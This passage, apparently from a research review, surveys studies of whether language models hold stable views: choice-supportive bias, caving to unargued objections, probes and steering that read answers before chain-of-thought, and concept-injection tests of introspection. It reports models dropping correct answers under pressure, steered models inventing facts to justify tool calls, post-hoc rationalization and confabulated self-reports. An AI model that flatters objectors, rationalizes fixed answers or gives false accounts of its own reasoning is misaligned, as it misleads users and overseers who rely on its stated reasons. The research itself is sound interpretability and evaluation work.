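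The model, usually Gemma 3 12B, answered once and then had a chance to change its answer after seeing advice from an invented second model, which agreed, disagreed or offered no answer. In half the conditions it could also see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". They could still read the model's original confidence from its logits, which would be impossible with a person who had forgotten their answer.

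Overall, the model changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when it couldn't, but these averages include the effect of the advice. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see and, judging from the reported averages, changed about 12% of the hidden ones. Seeing its own answer also raised its confidence in that answer by an average of 21 percentage points, though it had learned nothing new about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias and also found it in GPT-4o and o1-preview.

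On a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time. It changed its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown. Contested questions have no answer as plainly wrong as an odd number is here, so the model might be less likely to correct a poor pick.

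The bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time when that answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is good evidence that the model wasn't treating the visible answer as information about latitude, because another model's answer should have been at least as informative as its own. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. It could also arise without such a drive, because models learn from text in which speakers usually stand by what they have just said.

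The earlier model leans towards compulsory voting by 0.1 logits, so it picks that side 52% of the time at temperature 1. Suppose that having its first answer in the conversation adds 2 logits to whichever side it picked. If asked again in the same conversation, it would repeat its answer 89% of the time after picking compulsory voting and 87% of the time after picking voluntary voting. Two users could therefore come away with opposite impressions of what the model firmly believes. The 2-logit figure is invented, and nobody has yet measured this effect on contested questions.

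*From Drift to Coherence* describes a related pattern in multiple-choice questions. Over repeated rounds of resampling, models' probabilities drift at first and then settle, and giving the model a seed answer speeds up the settling. The settled probabilities may reflect the earlier answers as much as the question. Asking in a new conversation each time is therefore a better test of whether a view is stable, because later answers in the same conversation may only repeat the first.

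### Giving way to an objection

Even after a model's preference for its choice has strengthened, it can abandon that choice as soon as someone disagrees. In Wu's pressure condition, the experimenter said only that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Most of the models that had caught nearly every false attribution then gave up their own choice.

Some deference is reasonable on matters of taste, because if a user prefers the other chatbot reply, it may well be better for that user. That reasoning doesn't apply to questions with a correct answer. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, found that ChatGPT abandoned correct solutions to many maths and logic problems when a user challenged them with invalid and often absurd arguments.

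Kumaran and colleagues give a more precise picture of how much a model overreacts. If the model has confidence p in its answer and an adviser who is right with probability q disagrees, the odds that the model's answer is correct should become

p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

The model should therefore switch only if q, the adviser's reliability, is greater than p, the model's confidence. Gemma 3 12B switched far too often when its first answer was hidden.

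| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which switching makes sense | Confidence below which the model usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a two-option question, advice that is right half the time is no better than chance. A model with 70% confidence in its answer should ignore such advice, but this model usually followed it. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, disagreement lowered the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while agreement raised it by almost exactly the right amount.

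When the model could see its first answer, it switched in 39.2% of the trials with opposing advice, compared with 85.0% when that answer was hidden. Many of those switches were sensible, because the advice was sometimes perfectly reliable. But the results explain how the same model can seem both stubborn and spineless in one conversation. It keeps an answer because the answer is its own, then drops it because somebody objects, and neither response necessarily reflects the answer's merits.

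An objection without an argument should influence a model's answer even less on a contested question than on a factual one. A user who says the model has a city's latitude wrong may have looked it up, whereas a user who says voting shouldn't be compulsory has shown only that someone disagrees, which was already clear because the question is contested. An argument, whether it comes with the objection or in the original prompt, may give the model a reason to answer differently.

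### Whether confident answers hold out longer

How often a model yields when challenged depends partly on how deferential its developer has made it, so it is more useful to identify stable views by which answers the model gives up. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* sets a minimum standard that it calls belief-consistency. On average, a model should not yield more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model that yields on 90% of its close calls and 80% of its firm answers meets this standard, while one that yields on 10% of its close calls and 20% of its firm answers does not, even though it yields much less often.

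In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with questions on code, maths, science and general facts. After each answer, they sent a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether the model kept its answer. They also measured the model's confidence in its first answer from the logits and, for open-weight models, from repeated sampling as well. They then scored how the rate of keeping answers changed with confidence, from +1 if it rose steadily to −1 if it fell steadily.

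| Model | Score using logits | Score using sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.879 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.836 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.563 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.436 | – |
| Mistral Small | 0.421 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.585 |

All the averages are positive, so models tend to defend their more confident answers. But the scores show only the direction of the relationship, so a model could score +1 even if its chance of keeping an answer rose only from 10% to 12% between its least and most confident answers.

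The results also depend heavily on how one measures confidence. On the general-knowledge questions, Llama scored −0.891 with logits, a nearly perfect tendency to give up its surest answers most often. With sampling it scored +0.636, meaning it tended to keep the answers it was surest of. One would need to know which measure, if either, identifies a model's firm views before concluding that it fails to defend them.

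Asking a model how confident it is also has problems. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models rated their confidence from 0 to 5 while a user tried to persuade them over several rounds. Models with lower initial ratings were more likely to change their answers. But those that changed had still started at 4.2 on average, which most readers would probably consider firm, and their ratings fell each round until they switched. On one set of yes-or-no questions, asking for the rating also made GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B much easier to persuade and Mistral 7B much harder.

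Confidence may be even less informative for models that reason at length. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that it barely predicted whether an answer was correct (a correlation of 0.07), and attributed this to overconfidence that builds up during long reasoning. This is a serious problem for factual questions but matters less for contested ones, where no agreed method identifies the correct answer and the aim is to measure how strongly the model leans. But if long reasoning makes a model equally sure of everything, its confidence can't be used to tell a stable view from a tie-break either.

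Simple instructions can improve belief-consistency. When Pal and colleagues told models to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about the rest, Llama's sampling score rose from 0.585 to 0.75. This suggests that some models have usable information about how firm their answers are but don't normally act on it when a user objects.

A researcher could measure the content gap for each contested question, then challenge each answer in a new conversation without giving an argument. If the answers the model gave up were mostly those with small gaps, users could learn something about how strongly it leans toward a position from how readily it defends it. The test would work poorly on a model that abandons its answers more than nine times in ten, as the typical model did under pressure in Wu's study, because there would be few defended answers to compare.

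## Predicting the answer from inside the model before it reasons

Researchers can challenge an answer after the model gives it, but they can also look for the answer in the model's internal state before it writes any reasoning. If they can already read the answer there, the reasoning may only be justifying it, which is the post-hoc rationalization described earlier.

### Cutting the reasoning short

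The early version of this test used only the model's output. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a large chatbot reason through multiple-choice questions from eight tests. They then cut off each chain of thought after every sentence in turn and asked for an answer. If the model already gives its eventual answer after one sentence, it probably didn't need the rest of the chain.

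The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model needed reasoning less on the science questions because it could already answer most of them without it. But on a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, even though the answers depended on reasoning more than they did in any other test except algebra. Reasoning can therefore change a model's answers without improving them, which matters for contested questions because accuracy does not apply to them.

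Lanham and colleagues distinguish post-hoc reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A model might choose compulsory voting because of accountability and then write a chain of thought that gives accountability as the reason. Cutting the chain short wouldn't change the answer, but the explanation would be true. An answer can also depend on every sentence of a chain that is unfaithful because it omits a hint in the prompt that influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues still treat post-hoc reasoning as a warning sign, because there is no strong reason to expect reasoning to be faithful if it doesn't affect the answer.

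### How a probe reads an answer

As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A probe is a simple classifier that extracts information from these numbers. The difference-of-means probe is one of the simplest kinds.

To build one, a researcher gives the model several hundred yes-or-no questions. For each question she records the activation x at one layer, at the last token before the reasoning starts, and notes whether the model eventually answered yes or no. She then averages the activations that led to yes, averages those that led to no, and subtracts:

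w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction that points from the typical "no" state towards the typical "yes" state. For a new question, she measures how well the activation lines up with that direction, using the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for yes and (1, 2) for no. Then w is (2, −1). A new question with the activation (3, 1) scores 0.71, and one with (1, 2) scores 0. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

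Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a random question the model answered yes has a higher score than a random question it answered no, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.9 means that the probe puts nine out of ten such pairs in the right order, not that it predicts 90% of answers. If yes and no are equally common and their scores form two bell curves of the same width, a probe with an AUC of 0.9 can predict at most about 82% of answers correctly.

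A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add a multiple of w to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering, and see whether its answer changes.

### Yes-or-no answers before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built such probes for five small chat models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The probes read the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the model starts to reason. In a separate test, they replaced the model's reasoning with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer.

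| Question | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence about a historical event contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 52%–78% |
| Is this action socially appropriate? | 0.993–0.998 | 10%–38% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 16%–54% |
| Does this follow from the stated order of three objects? | 0.688–0.878 | 18%–40% |

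The ranges cover the five models. The probes did worst on the ordering puzzles, where reasoning improved accuracy the most, as we'd expect if models work out those answers while writing. The anachronism questions show that probes can predict an answer before the model reasons even when that answer can still change. The probes predicted those answers almost perfectly, but each model changed more than half of them when given reasoning for the other side.

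For every model and task, steering along w flipped answers more often than steering equally far in an unrelated direction. The models often made up support for the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another, steered towards calling "telling on people" appropriate, equated it with whistleblowing and called it commendable. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion contradicted them.

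Cox and colleagues argue that such made-up support shows the model's reasoning is intact but serves a fixed answer. But in a random sample of 200 steered chains that they rechecked, their automatic judge had classed 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and only 47 as having false premises that did support the answer. They also acknowledge that the steering was still on when the model wrote its final answer, so it may have affected the answer directly.

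The questions about social behaviour come closest to contested ones, but in one example, whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate, anyone could guess the model's answer from the question. A probe that recognized pleasant-sounding actions would get a high AUC without detecting a decision. Cox and colleagues think their probes pick up general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a stored message like "my answer is A". Measuring how much the activations add would require comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only the text.

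The results were also weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Its answers were much harder to predict in advance, except on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect compared with steering in an unrelated direction.

### Decisions about using a tool

Early decisions do show up in reasoning models on a different task. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model will call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. For Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a probe predicted the choice before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 on both sets of test requests. The predictions got worse shortly after the reasoning began but were nearly perfect by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

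Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the range was 11% to 79%. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool controlled the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it noted that the tool only adjusted the volume, reasoned that the user might want to play the song with it, and set the volume to 100.

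On one set of requests, two automatic judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B use a tool. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify this. Steering it away from tools produced less obvious rationalization. Of 27 cases where this changed the model's decision, 18 mainly showed longer hedging and 7 a fluent argument for the new decision. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model questioned whether it needed to know the state and then decided not to search.

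Steering towards tool use flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on those requests with reasoning on, but only 29% with it off. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, turning it on shouldn't have more than doubled the effect. The steering continued while the model reasoned, so it probably worked partly by changing what the model wrote, which the model then relied on. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning shifts towards a decision the researchers impose, but weaker evidence that the model's own decisions are final before the reasoning starts.

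### A wrong answer that shows up early

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had earlier answered incorrectly. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Of 210 replies, 194 recommended walking and 10 recommended driving. Nine of those ten came with extended reasoning switched on, but most replies in that mode were still wrong.

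Jo reproduced the mistake on an open model. Instead of Cox and colleagues' probe, he used an activation oracle, a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions in English about activations. He asked the oracle whether the open model was going to answer "walk" or "drive". The oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 cases when given activations from just before the open model first stated its recommendation, compared with 4 of 23 when given activations from unrelated prompts.

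Those 15 include five of the six replies that went on to recommend driving. If the reading is right, the model was leaning towards walking in those five replies before it recommended driving, but six replies are very few. The evidence for a lean before any reasoning is weaker still, because at the start of the reply the oracle's output was "walk" for only 6 of the 16 replies that later recommended walking.

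The oracle's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. As a check, Jo gave it activations that included the model's written recommendation to walk. It got 11 of 16 right when asked to choose between walk and drive, but only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model was going to give. A failure to find an early answer may therefore be due to the wording of the question, even if the answer is present.

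### A decision that forms during the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had the same model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. They found almost no early decision. They also made the comparison needed in light of Cox and colleagues' results, with a predictor that saw only the text.

| What the predictor used | AUC |
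|---|---|
| Text of the conversation only | 0.631 |
| Activations before reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations 25% to 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| Activations at the end of reasoning | 0.976 |

The activations before reasoning therefore added very little to what could be predicted from the text alone. Mendi and Bent then probed a version of the model fine-tuned to give its decision immediately, with reasoning off. They could read its decision from the prompt with an AUC of 0.997. Their method can evidently find an early decision when one exists, which makes the low figure for the reasoning model more credible. However, the fine-tuning changed more than the reasoning setting, so this isn't a clean comparison of one model with reasoning on and off.

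With reasoning off, the original model spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and at 23.2% with reasoning on. Its activations before reasoning already carried some information about what kind of help the conversation needed, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. A probe picked the right one of five categories about half the time. The model seems to recognize the situation before it reasons and work out what to do while reasoning.

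The result comes mainly from short, reconstructed extracts, but on full conversations Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond the text.

They also found that cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Some of the effect seen in the truncation test may therefore come from disrupting the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions somewhat closer to the originals, so its content mattered too.

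### The final answer or the next word

The jump to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning may be less impressive than it looks, because by then the model may have just written its decision or be about to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, show how misleading this can be. They gave models artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. At the point in the reasoning just before the model named a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that candidate and another to predict the model's final answer.

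For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to its chance level of 18.6%. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before. Someone who probed only at that last token could easily conclude that the model had already settled on an answer, when the probe may have detected only the next word.

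Han and colleagues found the opposite when Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about exam questions. The final answer was far easier to read from inside the model than the next option mentioned. The probe for the final answer beat the baseline by 40 percentage points even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking what the model would say rather than what was true. The model, task, probe and positions all differed from the puzzle experiment, so it is not known which difference reversed the result.

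Han and colleagues recommend training a second probe on the next candidate the model will mention and calculating the chance level for each probe separately. They also recommend repeating the test with shuffled labels and at positions where no candidate is about to appear. Before treating a failed probe as evidence that no answer is there, researchers should add a known answer signal to the activations and check that the probe finds it. A probe that never trained properly is not evidence either way. Han and colleagues' own steering test failed such a check. It changed none of 400 answers even when they steered at the position where the model writes its answer, so they draw no conclusion about cause.

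The simplest form of this objection does not apply to Cox and colleagues' probes, because they read the model before it starts reasoning. But a chain of thought can begin with the answer. The model that defended telling on people wrote in its first sentence that doing so was commendable. A probe placed just before such a sentence may be detecting an answer the model is about to write, with the reasoning coming after it.

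### Telling an early view from an early tie-break

If a probe passes all these checks and predicts "compulsory" before the model has reasoned about voting, the model was already leaning toward that answer. But the probe doesn't show why. A settled view should be detectable early, just as someone who has opposed the death penalty for twenty years doesn't have to work out her position each time. A habit of choosing the first option would also be detectable early, because the prompt already contains the order of the options.

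Failing to find an answer before the model reasons is just as ambiguous. As in Shkolnikov's game with the secret choice, the model's state before reasoning is the same in every run of a prompt. If a model backs compulsory voting in 52 runs out of 100, no probe of that state can predict which 52. The answer may depend on careful reasoning or on the first word the software happened to draw.

An experiment could separate views from tie-breaks by combining probes with the swap test. A researcher would ask many contested questions with the options in both orders, and use the answers to sort the questions into close and clear choices. She would train a probe on some of the questions to predict which option the model will choose, then apply it to the rest. If a score of zero means no lean, the earlier rule for log-odds also applies to the probe's scores for compulsory voting. Half the sum of the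 scores in the two orders is the content part, and half their difference is the order part.

If the probe detects the model's views, the content part should be large for clear choices and shrink as the choices get closer. If position breaks the ties, the order part should dominate for close choices and predict which option the model picks. If the content part is just as large for close choices, that would suggest the probe is detecting something else, such as the topic.

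Steering could then test whether the early state affects the answer. The researcher would steer the model only until it starts reasoning, then let it reason without interference. Close choices should flip under weaker steering than clear ones.

No one seems to have published this experiment, though several studies contain parts of it. Buchanan and Foster did the behavioural half with investment portfolios and found that position decided more choices when the options were more closely matched. They measured this from the answers, not from the model's internal state before it reasoned.

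*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) shows why it is essential to test with the options in both orders. Its evaluator used a model's internal states to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The evaluator's accuracy was 94.9% when the preferred reply always came first, but 19.2% when the replies were swapped. The part of its scores that depended on order was on average 1.5 times as large as the part that depended on content. The content part alone predicted the preferred reply only 64.7% of the time.

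Giving a model identical options would guarantee a tie for comparison. *Maya a1* (2026) reports such a test on a decision model that doesn't write its output token by token. Training on shuffled options removed most of the flips that depended on content, but the model still chose certain positions somewhat more often when the options were identical.

There is also some evidence that probes can measure how strong a preference is, as the experiment would require. In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-4B partly recovered (with a correlation of 0.576) how strongly written English favours one order of a word pair over the other, as in "salt and pepper". That preference reflects common usage, which is very different from a political opinion.

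Cox and colleagues' design comes closest. They shuffled the order of the options from one question to the next, so the probe's labels did not just record the letter A or B. They would still need to ask contested questions, present each one with its options in both orders, and compare close choices with clear ones.

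## Whether models can report their internal states

Reading a model's internal state with a probe takes access to the network and a lot of checking. Asking the model would be much simpler. After picking compulsory voting, it could report whether it already leaned that way, how strongly, and whether the order of the options affected its choice. But such reports, like stated reasons, can be fluent even if nothing inside the model matches them. To test a report, a researcher has to know the internal state independently, for example by implanting it in the model.

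### What counts as introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to show introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | A description that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct. | A model claims to know something it doesn't know. |
| Grounding | The state causes the description, so a different state would have produced a different one. | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, but only because training taught it to. |
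| Internality | The influence runs inside the network, not through text the model has already written. | A model works out that a user has tricked it past its restrictions by reading its own strange replies. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers something about the state before or while describing it. | A researcher stimulates the concept "love". Asked for its thoughts, the model starts with "I am thinking about" and the next word comes out as "love". |

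The last example passes the other three tests. The description is accurate, the stimulated state caused it, and no earlier text revealed the answer. But the same stimulation might also have made the model finish "My favourite song is about" with "love", so the description need not involve the model recognising its own state. A stated reason can fail in the same way. If the idea of accountability is active while a model explains its vote, the word may appear in the explanation even if the model hasn't registered that accountability affected its choice.

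Lindsey tests the fourth criterion only indirectly, by checking in his main experiment whether the model notices an unexpected thought. The concept alone can't lead the model to answer "yes", so the model also needs some internal sign that the thought is out of place.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a looser definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. In one example that doesn't meet this definition, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They conclude that the description mimics what human writers say about their work.

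Their other example passes. Gemini 1.0 Pro has no direct access to its temperature setting, but at a low temperature it correctly estimated that the setting was low, because its replies had been consistent and unsurprising. There is a causal link from the temperature to the estimate, but it runs through the model's own output, so this isn't introspection by Lindsey's third criterion. Lindsey also describes an objection from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song and colleagues, 2025), which argues that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. Another model could presumably read the same replies and make the same guess.

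The stricter definition is more useful to someone reading a model's answer about voting, because if the model infers its reasons from its own reply, the reader could do the same. Inference from output can still reveal something important about the model, such as that it picked the first option in all of a hundred answers.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's method, concept injection, is a form of steering. The difference is that he asks whether the model reports the change, not just whether its behaviour changes. To find a direction that stands for "bread", he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activation just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words:

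v = a(bread) − mean of a(other words)

In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials. He asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. In injection trials, he added the direction to the model's activations h at one layer, multiplied by a strength α, from just before that question until the end of the reply:

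h → h + αv

A second model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, said that there was an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported detecting the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model that starts talking about bread can infer from its own words that a thought about bread was injected.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 concepts. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the most effective strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Choosing the best of many settings inflates this figure somewhat, but Opus 4.1 also scored 18% with a slightly different question. Opus 4.1 was best at abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

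The publicly released models produced no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so a "yes" from Opus 4.1 is good evidence of an injection in this set-up. Its denials are not good evidence that there was none. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model denies the 80% of injections that it fails to report correctly, 44% of its denials are wrong. In one case where the injected concept was "ocean", it said that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

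An injection might also just make the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The same injections didn't make the model say yes to these more often.

Even successful replies often contain details that nobody can verify. After Lindsey injected a direction associated with text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting and described it as overly intense. The experiment supports the report of loudness, but the intensity may be invented. When he injected 100 random directions at a much higher strength, the model detected 9 and named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern. It correctly reported an injection in those cases but probably made up the content.

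Telling the model about injections helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. But only 2 of the 50 replies suggested it had recognized the injected concept.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) replicates the basic finding in Qwen-32B, an open-weight model, with a stricter procedure. It applied steering only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, so any later sign of the injection had to come from the stored results of that turn. Models may also be capable of more than they normally show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that detection improved by about 50% after removing the internal directions associated with refusing requests, and by about 75% after adding a trained steering vector.

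### A word the model didn't choose

In Wu's experiment, the model's real choice stayed in the conversation, so the model could detect a false claim about it by rereading. Lindsey made this impossible by falsifying the model's own reply.

He showed the model a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crooked on a wall, and asked what word it brought to mind. Before the model could answer, he wrote a random word, such as "bread", into its reply, a technique called prefilling. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Opus 4.1 typically apologized and called it an accident.

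That response doesn't require introspection, because anyone reading the conversation could tell that "bread" is an odd reply to a sentence about a painting. The model might have reread the sentence, worked out what it would have said and noticed the mismatch. Or it might have used what it had computed before "bread" appeared.

To distinguish these explanations, Lindsey kept the text the same and added the direction for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, using trials with no injection and trials with an unrelated concept as controls. Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often when "bread" was injected. Injecting it after the prefilled word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the word.

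Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops in how often they disowned the word, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller drops. Lindsey measured each model at the layer and strength that worked best for it. For Opus 4.1, that layer was slightly past the middle of the network, and injecting at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect. The two abilities therefore probably rely on different mechanisms.

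This is good evidence that the model's report of its intention depended on an earlier internal state. But when the model accepted "bread" as intentional, its report was wrong about where the word came from, because Lindsey had written it and the injected state had no part in producing it. The model seems to have checked whether the word fitted what it had represented earlier, but a word can fit an earlier state that didn't cause it.

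The model also confabulated a reason for saying "bread". Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes how it claimed to have been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after a line about a crooked painting. It then backed away from this explanation, apparently because it was so strange. Its claim to have meant the word, however, was grounded in an internal state.

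Whether the injected state was an intention is also debatable. Lindsey injected the concept while the model was reading the sentence, and asked what word the sentence brought to mind. A model with "bread" active then has a good basis for answering "bread", even if it never planned to say it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection hadn't simply changed what it read. The possibilities he describes range from recomputing the answer from the raw text to consulting a stored plan, and the model may use something in between.

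*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found signs of such plans without injecting anything. Given an open-ended prompt, the topic of a chat model's reply was largely set before the model wrote its first word. A prefill on a different topic made the model's next-word predictions less certain. More generally, each of five large chat models made more certain predictions when continuing its own replies than when continuing the other four models' replies to the same prompts. This effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters.

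The models could also say when someone had prefilled a reply. But G. and Lindsey report that the models do this through a different mechanism from the one behind the change in certainty, and that this mechanism starts working only just before the model has to make the judgment. A model's report is therefore closer to a judgment made on request than to a running record of what it meant to say, and the model can treat text as its own in one sense without relying on that when asked whether the text was prefilled.

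Suppose a model favours compulsory voting by only 0.1 logits, but random sampling produces voluntary voting. If someone asks whether it meant to say that, checking whether the answer fits what the model would say will find nothing wrong, because the answer had a probability of 48%. The model would have claimed the opposite answer just as readily. With a gap of 3 logits, the less likely answer has a probability of about 5%, so the model might disown it. How often a model disowns a prefilled answer could therefore roughly measure how close the choice was.

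Like a probe, a model's report of its internal state wouldn't reveal whether one option's clear lead over the others came from a stable view or from the option's position, because "I meant to say that" could be true in both cases.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Researchers can also test for privileged access without reading or changing a model's activations. A model that has privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than an equally well-informed observer can.

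Binder and colleagues reported such an advantage in 2024. They trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict those same responses. The models predicted their own responses more accurately than the other models did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that the training may have created this ability, and that a model could succeed by simulating its own response without examining how it produces that response.

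Another problem is that a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. Two models with nearly the same training would also predict each other well, although neither has access to the other's internal states. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song and colleagues, 2025) tested for this using judgments about language. According to Lindsey's summary, models predicted other models better the more similar they were, and predicted themselves no better than this similarity would suggest. Lindsey thinks models do predict themselves better, because the predicting model and the predicted model have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't show awareness of their own processing.

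Lindsey also mentions a test by Laine and colleagues that comes close to a tie-break. They gave models situations in which two decision rules applied equally well, and asked each model which rule it would use. Every model scored only slightly above chance, although some were fairly good at predicting their other outputs. The models are now old, but users would most like to know what will settle the answer in cases like these.

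Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did a similar test with ethical dilemmas, which resemble contested questions more closely than judgments about grammar do. For each dilemma, a model reasoned step by step and chose between two actions, ten times over. This gave a distribution p. The researchers then asked the model to predict its eventual choice without reasoning, which gave p′, and separately asked it to answer the dilemma without reasoning, which gave p*. A model that knows something about where its reasoning will lead should make

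KL(p‖p′) smaller than KL(p‖p*)

where KL, as before, measures how far one distribution lies from another. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Across this and three other tasks, such as predicting a particular word in its own reply, models also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

That comparison doesn't rule out the similarity explanation, because the other models differed in many ways. The result with GPT-5.2 is harder to dismiss, but it may not involve introspection. Naphade and colleagues found that asking a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, for a prediction made it spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma. Transferring this attention pattern to the immediate answer accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the prediction and the immediate answer. They suggest that asking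 for a prediction leads the model to process the dilemma more carefully, much as reasoning would.

People asked whether they support compulsory voting also often think about voting rather than about themselves. Singh and colleagues mention philosophers who treat this as a way of knowing one's own beliefs, since considering whether something is true tells you whether you believe it. This works well for a stable view, because thinking about the question again should lead to the same answer. But it can't reveal a tie-break. If a model chose compulsory voting because it was option A, thinking about voting again will only turn up more considerations about voting.

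### Noticing an injection or noticing something odd

Singh and colleagues argue that a model introspects in the strong sense only if its report depends on something the input doesn't reveal and comes from a representation of the model's own state. They compare a model that meets the second requirement to a program that can obtain descriptions of its own variables as well as use them. A language model uses its internal state for everything it does, so using that state to answer a question isn't enough to meet this requirement.

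They first reexamined a study by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models seemed to learn to report their own activations. Ji-An's team took sentences describing actions, such as telling a baby that you love or hate her, and sorted them into two groups according to the model's activations. They then showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. But simple classifiers given only the input words, before the network had processed them in context, matched or exceeded the model's accuracy. The model could therefore have learned an ordinary distinction between sentences.

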